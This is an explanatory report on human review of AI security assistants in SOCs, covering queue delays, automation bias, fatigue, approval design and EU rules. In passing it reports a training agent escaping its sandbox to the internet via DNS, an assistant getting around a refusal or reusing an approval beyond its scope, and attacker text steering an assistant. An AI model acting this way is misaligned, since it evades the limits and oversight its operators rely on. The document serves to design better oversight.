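| 11.75 | 98% | 4 hours |

The time includes the five minutes that an average case takes to review. Waits get so long near full capacity because the analyst can't use idle minutes in a quiet spell to review cases that haven't arrived yet. With little spare time, the analyst may need all night to clear the backlog from one busy half-hour.

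The model is crude because real alerts arrive in bursts, and a tired analyst may speed up by checking less. The four-hour figure is also a long-run average that would be reached only after weeks of unbroken load, so an analyst who starts the night with no backlog would usually respond faster. But it is hard to avoid the basic pattern that the more often the company asks a person, the longer each request waits.

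Suppose the company gets 11 cases an hour, then requires a person to approve every block, adding 0.75 cases an hour. The average time to a decision rises from one hour to four for both old and new cases, and the number of unresolved cases rises from 11 to 47. The rule is meant to prevent mistaken blocks, but it also gives attackers whose cases are in the queue three more hours on average. Some cases that were worth asking a person about are now better handled automatically.

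An attacker could exploit the queue with only a few extra alerts. On a quiet night with six cases an hour, fewer than six more an hour would bring the analyst to 98% of capacity. Automated triage can also fill the queue. At AIDA's investigation load of 18.4%, about 65 alerts an hour would take all of this analyst's time.

Acting automatically doesn't necessarily shorten the analysts' queue, because under human supervision someone still has to check the action. It helps only if checking an action afterward is quicker than approving it beforehand, or if the check can wait until morning.

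Hiring a second analyst helps more than one might expect. In the same model, having two analysts share the queue would cut the average time at 11.75 cases an hour from four hours to under seven minutes. A company that can't afford a second analyst all night might have one on call for when the queue passes a certain length.

### Putting urgent cases first

A company can also have the analyst always take urgent cases next. If one of the 11.75 cases an hour is urgent, then in the simple model urgent cases would get a decision in about ten minutes on average, and the rest would take about 4 hours 20 minutes instead of four hours. This is well worth doing if the software can tell which cases are urgent.

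*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes AIP, a system Microsoft tested in 2026. AIP ranks incidents (groups of related alerts) in Microsoft Defender by how urgently someone should investigate them. It doesn't decide whether an incident is a real attack.

AIP borrows its method from search engines. It breaks each incident into features, such as the detection rule that matched, the attack technique and whether a domain controller is involved. Each feature earns points according to how rare it is across customers and how often it appears in the incident:

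score = sum over features of (rarity × adjusted count)

Before other adjustments, a feature found in one incident in 1,000 counts three times as much as one found in one incident in ten. In an incident of average length, a feature that appears ten times counts only two and a half times as much as one that appears once, which keeps a noisy rule from pushing its incidents to the top. Microsoft's researchers can also lower the weight of a rare but unimportant feature or raise the weight of a dangerous one.

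To test the ranking, security researchers reviewed incident queues from 1,000 organisations without seeing AIP's scores and picked the incidents that deserved attention first.

| Method of ordering | Share of its top ten that matched the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Time | 13.7% |
| Highest severity label | 52.1% |
| AIP without the researchers' weights | 79.3% |
| AIP | 92.8% |

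The advantage over severity labels is large, and the blind review makes it fairly convincing. Some of it may come from shared opinions, since both the weights and the correct answers were based on security researchers' judgement. The test also doesn't establish that the incidents the experts favoured would have done the most damage.

After Microsoft released the feature, Freitas and colleagues compared how analysts treated AIP's top ten each day with how they treated the ten that severity labels would have put first, across 473,000 daily queues. Analysts opened the alert details of AIP's choices 5.8% more often, and total views were 17.5% higher. Where the two lists disagreed, analysts were 56.3% more likely to look into AIP's choices.

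These figures can't prove that AIP chose better incidents, because AIP had already sorted the list analysts saw. Incidents that only AIP favoured were near the top, while those that only the severity labels favoured were further down. If analysts opened 25% of the top ten incidents and 16% of those below, regardless of content, they would open AIP's choices 56% more often even if those incidents were no more urgent. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the results as evidence of engagement, not of productivity or of the incidents' value.

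The same caution applies to the finding that users kept AIP's order in 97.4% of sessions, because AIP was the default and people often leave defaults alone. A better study would randomly assign some organisations to severity ordering and compare how quickly each group contained real attacks. Researchers would still need to check the incidents at the bottom of both queues, since analysts may never reach attacks ranked there.

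### Training a model to choose what to pass on

An assistant needs a way to choose which cases go into the queue. The usual method is to send cases where the model's confidence is low, without considering whether a person would do any better.

In learning to defer, developers train a model to make that comparison. The training data contain past cases, the correct answers and what analysts decided. For each case, the model either decides by itself or defers to a person. Training penalises it for its own errors when it decides, and for the analyst's errors plus a fee for the analyst's time when it defers. The model should therefore learn to defer when

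expected loss from its own decision > expected loss from the analyst's decision + cost of review

In this invented example, a wrong decision costs $1,000 and a review costs $50.

| Type of alert | Model wrong | Analyst wrong | Loss if the model decides | Loss if it defers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded script from a known administration tool | 2% | 1% | $20 | $60 | Model |
| Service account on an unfamiliar machine | 20% | 5% | $200 | $100 | Analyst |
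| Faint pattern in network traffic | 20% | 25% | $200 | $300 | Model |

A confidence threshold would treat the service account and the network traffic alike, because the model is wrong equally often on both. Learning to defer sends only the service account to the analyst, who might know about the payroll job. The network traffic stays with the model, since a person would be slightly worse at it and cost more.

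The review fee should change with the length of the queue. If a long backlog raised it from $50 to $200, deferring the service-account alert would cost $250, and it would be better for the model to decide without review. If developers set the fee during a quiet month and don't update it, the model will send too many cases to people when the queue grows.

Researchers have started to apply this to security alerts. Ndichu and colleagues include a 2025 preprint on a version called Learning to Defer with Human Feedback among the 87 main studies in their survey. They waived their usual publication requirements for it because they judged its methods transparent and its subject directly relevant. Their general warning that few of the systems they reviewed have been tested in working SOCs applies here too.

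A working SOC would also have trouble supplying the training data. If an analyst wrongly dismissed an attack and nobody found out, the records will show a correct decision, and the model will learn to overestimate analysts' accuracy on that type of alert. Once the model stops deferring a type of alert, the SOC stops collecting analysts' decisions on it and may not notice if the model becomes less accurate. Sending a small random sample of the model's decisions to analysts would help with both problems, but reviewing them would take some of the time the model was supposed to save.

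### When nobody answers

Even a well-chosen request may get no answer, so the system needs a default. The analyst might be asleep, dealing with another attack, or unsure who has the authority to approve the request.

OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule after the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the plan in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces suspicious activity. If an agent has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

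On 27 June, staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new plan, they would need to show that continuing was safe. This requirement makes sense for a training run, because a mistaken pause wastes time and computing power but rarely harms anyone outside the company.

The plan could take an hour if the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, which is enough time for about 1,500 commands at the speed CrowdStrike reports. Because people do the pausing, the plan also works less well when a team never sees the page than when it sees the page but can't reach a conclusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as an end goal.

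On 20 September, an agent in training that wasn't supposed to have internet access found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It sent at least 20, including one about the capital of France. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes.

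A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

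The questions were harmless, but the failure shows why an acknowledgement shouldn't count as a response. Somebody did answer, so a system that counted acknowledgements would have recorded a successful response in three minutes. The timer should keep running until someone records a decision, and the system should confirm that the pause took effect. Companies should also test the automatic stop before relying on it.

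Pausing everything is a worse default for the payroll company because the company doesn't control the intruder, and the attack would continue while the assistant was paused. The default therefore has to depend on the request.

| Request waiting for an answer | Reasonable default if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the alert | Keep it open and page a second person |
| Block the unfamiliar machine | Block it if the threshold is met, and page someone to check before 06:00 |
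| Wipe the payroll server | Don't wipe it |
| Let the assistant continue after it tried to get around a refusal | Suspend the assistant's access and give the alert to a person |

For the block, the company can apply the threshold again each time a page goes unanswered. The decision then depends on how much longer the wait will probably last, not on losses so far, which acting now can't recover. A long silence can suggest a long wait ahead. An analyst who usually answers within five minutes and hasn't answered after twenty may not answer for hours.

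Suppose there is a 30% chance of an attack, a mistaken block costs $20,000 and an attack causes losses of $1,000 a minute. The assistant should act without waiting any longer once it expects an answer to take more than about another 47 minutes. It might therefore be right to ask at 02:20 and act alone at 02:40, even though it has learned nothing new about the login.

Making the block expire at 05:45 would prevent a mistake from stopping payroll, but it would also let a real intruder back in at a predictable time. It would be safer to start paging more senior people well before then, including whoever is responsible for payroll, and to decide in advance whether the block should stay if none of them answers.

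## What human review catches and misses

An answer from the night analyst at 02:20 helps only if the analyst could have noticed a mistake in the request and stopped the action. That requires enough time, the relevant evidence, the knowledge to disagree and the authority to refuse. An outsourced analyst might have ten minutes but see only the assistant's summary, know nothing about the 06:00 payroll run, and work under a contract that lets them approve containment but not refuse it.

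Without all four conditions, clicking "Approve" only records consent. Neither the log entry nor the approval rate shows whether the conditions were met, because nearly all of a good assistant's requests should be approved anyway. A company can find out only by checking how reviewers handle requests that should be rejected. Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions can misjudge a case, as OpenAI's on-call staff may have done on 27 June.

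A reviewer who reads only a language model's summary of an incident can't notice what the summary omits. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or added errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The best measurement of it in security work is in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an assistant that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (emails that try to trick people into giving up passwords or running malware).

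Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw the assistant's verdicts and explanations, and a control group saw neither. A third group got the emails in the assistant's order without being told about the assistant. The assistant had made no mistakes on these emails, so he created some by reversing a few verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

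| Assistant's verdict | Analyst's possible error | Error rate with verdict shown | Error rate in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | Misses a malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| "Not malicious", right | Flags a harmless email | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Flags a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| "Malicious", right | Misses a malicious email | 12% | 18% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, but those in the first two are much clearer. A wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack, while a correct one prevented many false alarms.

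Overall accuracy doesn't show this trade-off. Suppose the assistant labels 100 emails "not malicious" and is right about 95 of them, the accuracy Bono told analysts to expect. At the measured rates, analysts would judge about 66 of the emails correctly without seeing the verdicts and about 84 with them, but missed attacks would rise from about 0.9 to 2.3. That is one extra missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided, a bad trade-off if a missed attack costs $200,000.

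Some of the participants' apparent bias toward following the assistant may have been a reasonable response to the experiment's incentives. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. If the assistant called an email harmless and had a 95% chance of being right, agreeing was worth 0.95 points on average and disagreeing 0.2.

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the assistant marks harmless, because they will probably agree with it anyway. On his figures, analysts who saw the verdicts and reviewed only the emails marked malicious found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, which did not see the verdicts. But the control group caught 83% of the attacks that the assistant had supposedly missed, which is a reason to hide the verdicts from reviewers. Hiding them on every email would bring back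 the false alarms, so a SOC could instead have analysts review a random sample of the emails marked harmless without seeing the verdicts.

Research outside security is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Bono's participants were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise evidently gives little protection against a wrong dismissal.

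The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that lets reviewers approve an action with one click but requires them to fill in a form to reject it would create the same problem.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue can affect an analyst who has never used an AI assistant. After hundreds of false alarms, people check less carefully or stop checking some alerts altogether. Ndichu and colleagues define it through three measures: the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in decision quality during a shift,

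ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours. If an analyst gets 90% of alerts right at 22:00 and 80% at 05:00, the fall is ten percentage points.

Hardly any studies have measured that fall directly. The closest result comes from a test that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, ran in July and August 2025. CSA randomly assigned 148 people with experience in SOC or incident-response work to investigate two alerts with or without an assistant made by Dropzone AI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The company is a corporate member of CSA and supported the project, though CSA says it had no influence on the content.

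The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) scored the completeness of each investigation on seven expected steps. Its *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without the AI assistant, and by 16% with it. CSA attributes the drop to fatigue, but the first alert concerned public access to an Amazon storage bucket and the second concerned failed logins to Microsoft Entra, so the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly. The comparison also covers only two investigations, so it may not show how fatigue affects analysts over a night shift.

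The accuracy figures don't support the fatigue explanation very well either. The share of correct conclusions fell 12 percentage points between the first and second alerts for analysts with the assistant, from 97% to 85%, but only five points for those without it, from 68% to 63%.

The assistant's benefit on each alert is more convincing. Analysts who used it were 22 to 29 percentage points more accurate and finished 45% to 61% faster. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that both groups rated their confidence at about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. These ratings aren't evidence that analysts avoided relying on the assistant too much, although the article treats them that way. CSA's accounts mention no planted mistakes like Bono's, and a test without mistakes can't show whether people would follow one. The unassisted group was just as confident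 despite being wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the review.

A SOC could measure fatigue properly by giving analysts similar test alerts at the start and end of their shifts, in random order.

### Loss of skill

Loss of skill develops more slowly than fatigue or overtrust. An analyst who hasn't decoded a suspicious script for a year may be alert and distrust the assistant, but still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

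There appears to be no good measurement of whether using AI erodes reviewers' skills in security work, but there is one from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the difference.

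Security staff also expect analysts to lose skills by relying on language models. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared this to people losing the ability to read a paper map, and worried about a generation of analysts who couldn't work without the models. Others pointed out that only experts reliably notice a model's mistakes, although juniors seem to benefit most from using one. If the assistant takes over first-line triage, the SOC also loses the work that helped juniors become experts.

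Sending more cases to human reviewers gives them practice but also tires them. Practising on a few old cases each week without the assistant would preserve some of their skill without adding much work.

### What 25 practitioners would delegate

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them worked with a SOC and had used language models. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or security chiefs, and three were "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to test its defences. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses for language models, rated them by impact and feasibility, and drew their ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design and rate five risks.

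The security practitioners were most willing to delegate language tasks, and many already used models to write reports, summarise threat news or explain logs from unfamiliar devices. Most rejected handing over core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis, and preferred models to assist with triage rather than automate it.

One analyst considered automatic response too risky, while security chiefs said that alert volumes left them no choice. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a model to automate part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

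The biggest change was that these practitioners worried less about false alarms, the traditional complaint of SOC staff, than about attacks that a trusted model would dismiss. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

A SOC manager described how a model could end up making decisions that nobody meant to give it. People find that the model works well, skip a review because skipping is easier, and then skip more of them. Participants also blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and models' persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Some thought that sharing a decision with an AI made analysts feel less responsible for it.

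A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But extra false alarms add to the fatigue that makes people miss attacks, so a SOC should base the balance between false alarms and missed attacks on how many extra cases its analysts can investigate.

The safeguards that participants recommended were often not the ones they used.

| Proposed safeguard | What participants reported doing |
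|---|---|
| Have experienced staff check the output | Several described this as standing practice |
| Let the model look up the organisation's own documents before answering | Nearly all mentioned it, but only one used it |
| Train a model on the SOC's own data | Nobody had done it |
| Host the model privately | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC |
| Restrict what staff may enter | One security chief said employees sent data to private email accounts to use ChatGPT |
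| Ask the model for reasons and sources | Some warned that it can give good-sounding reasons for a wrong answer |

Interviews can't show how often models make mistakes or how many of those mistakes reviewers catch. An analyst who says that colleagues cross-check everything may be describing policy more than everyday practice. The interviewers introduced over-reliance as one of five risks, which may have made it more prominent, although participants had already raised their own concerns. Most participants came from Western Europe, and people interested in language models were more likely to volunteer. A German ministry and the company nicos AG helped fund the work.

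### What analysts ask when nobody is interviewing them

Usage logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people did. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, funded the research.

About 31% of the questions were about commands, usually what a particular one did, and 22% were requests to write or improve text. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence they can use to make their own decisions.

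The 4% is weaker support for this than it looks. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from entering confidential data, so it often lacked the information needed for a verdict. Analysts may have asked for fewer verdicts because they knew this. An explanation can also determine an analyst's decision without including a verdict. If the payroll analyst reads in GPT-4's answer that the script looks like routine maintenance, the analyst will probably dismiss the alert. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right or improved anyone's decisions.

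Use was very uneven, too. One analyst asked roughly 600 of the questions, while 34 of the 45 were light users.

### Four ways to present a case

The payroll request could begin with the assistant's verdict, or with the login record so that the analyst can form a view first. It could also list what nobody has checked, or include the best argument against the proposed action.

| Presentation | Possible benefit | Possible problem | Tested with analysts? |
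|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Fast, and helpful when the assistant is right | Analysts follow wrong dismissals | Yes, by Bono |
| Evidence first | The analyst can form an independent view | Slower, and the assistant still chooses the evidence | Singh and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it |
| Missing evidence listed | Shows what the conclusion doesn't rest on | A long list on every alert becomes noise | No test among the studies discussed here |
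| Counter-argument included | Gives the analyst a reason to doubt | A weak objection may sound as good as a strong one | Only with language models |

Bono's experiment compared showing a verdict with showing none, so it doesn't establish that moving the verdict further down the page would help. Singh and colleagues mention research on delaying an AI's answer. The delay can reduce over-reliance but can also lead people to ignore good advice.

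The evidence on counter-arguments comes from AIDA, where another model judged the challenger's arguments. Tsegai and colleagues told that model to base its confidence on the quality of the evidence, not on how persuasive the arguments were. Human reviewers need the same advice, but nobody knows how well they would follow it in the middle of the night.

Confidence scores are a popular addition, but they are also untested. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a way to display them and describes a 40-person experiment, but leaves running it for future work.

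### An approval request for a tired reviewer

At 02:20, a badly designed system might send the analyst this:

> The assistant wants to disable the payroll service account. Approve?

It takes about two seconds to read and leaves out almost everything the analyst needs. A better request could look like this.

| Part | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should we disable the payroll service account? Please answer by 02:35. |
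| If we do | Payroll can't run at 06:00 unless an administrator re-enables the account. |
| If we don't | If this is an intruder, they can keep using the account. |
| What we found | At 02:10 the account logged in from an unfamiliar machine and ran an encoded script. |
| What we haven't checked | Whether anyone moved the payroll job, because the change records timed out at 02:14. We also haven't decoded the script. |
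| Why this could be a mistake | An administrator may have moved the job to that machine. |
| Smaller step | Block only the unfamiliar machine. This will also stop payroll if the job now runs there. |
| Choices | Disable the account / Block the machine / Do neither / I can't tell, call the duty manager |

The request has no recommendation because the analyst should weigh the evidence before seeing one. This is a judgement call, since there has been little testing, and a SOC could instead show the recommendation after the analyst makes a first choice. The consequences come near the top in case a tired analyst stops reading halfway. Each choice takes one click, so refusing is as easy as approving. An analyst who doesn't know enough to decide can choose "I can't tell" instead of guessing.

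The assistant shouldn't write the whole request itself. Ordinary software can fill in the failed search from an evidence record like AIDA's ledger, and the company can write the consequences for its important accounts in advance. The request should also leave out text from the script or clearly mark it as untrusted, because an attacker's fake maintenance note could persuade the analyst as easily as it could persuade the assistant.

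An approval should apply only to the exact command the analyst saw, and only for a few minutes. Otherwise the assistant could get approval to disable one account and use that approval to disable forty.

To test whether the new request works, the company can occasionally send analysts a wrong one that has no effect if they approve it. Analysts should know that such tests happen but not when. A few tests won't prove much, because analysts who miss about one in four wrong requests could still stop ten in a row.

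### What the rules require

Practitioners are confused about the law. One European analyst told Thurner and colleagues that there were no regulations "at all", while a European engineer considered the rules "showstoppers". Both are wrong about an assistant like the one in the payroll case.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover evidence, knowledge and power fairly well, but neither explicitly requires that a reviewer have enough time.

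Most SOC assistants probably aren't high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The recital covers only this item on the list, and while recitals guide how courts read a law, they can't override its articles. A security system that evaluates employees' behaviour to find disloyal staff could still be high-risk under the Act's provisions on employment.

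The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 14 is still a good checklist for a SOC in the meantime.

NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive that covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors. Each member state puts it into national law. Article 23 sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents, broadly those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others.

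| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Final report | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Using an assistant makes it harder to say when a company "became aware" of an intrusion. If the assistant recognises one at 02:12 and nobody reads its message until 09:00, a regulator might ask why the company wasn't aware nearly seven hours earlier. The safest approach is to count the reporting deadline from the assistant's message and make sure a person sees it quickly. The assistant's mistakes could also be reportable, since wrongly isolating a critical server might disrupt services as badly as an attack.

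The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Companies can use this voluntary guidance to organise their controls.

### Who answers for an approved decision

Suppose the analyst approves disabling the account, the login turns out to be harmless, and nobody gets paid. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor. He added that customers whose data criminals had encrypted wouldn't care about the technology and would want somebody to be accountable.

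The company is usually responsible to people outside it. It owes the employees their wages, and under NIS2 it can't hand its duties to an assistant or an outside SOC. Article 20 requires senior management to approve and oversee the company's security measures, and allows national law to hold managers liable for failures. The company may be able to recover some of the loss from the vendor or the outsourced SOC, depending on the contract and national law.

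Inside the company, blame for a mistaken approval should depend on whether the analyst had a real chance to prevent the error. An analyst who saw a note that payroll would fail, had time to read it and approved anyway made a mistake and should answer for it. If the analyst received only "Approve?", the people who designed the request and set the analyst's caseload bear more of the responsibility.

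Spreading responsibility this way is risky because people may take less care when they expect to share the blame. The company can reduce this risk by naming in advance who decides about payroll at night, who keeps the information in the request correct and who can overrule the assistant. It should also save exactly what the analyst saw and when, because the final log entry would only show that somebody clicked "Approve".
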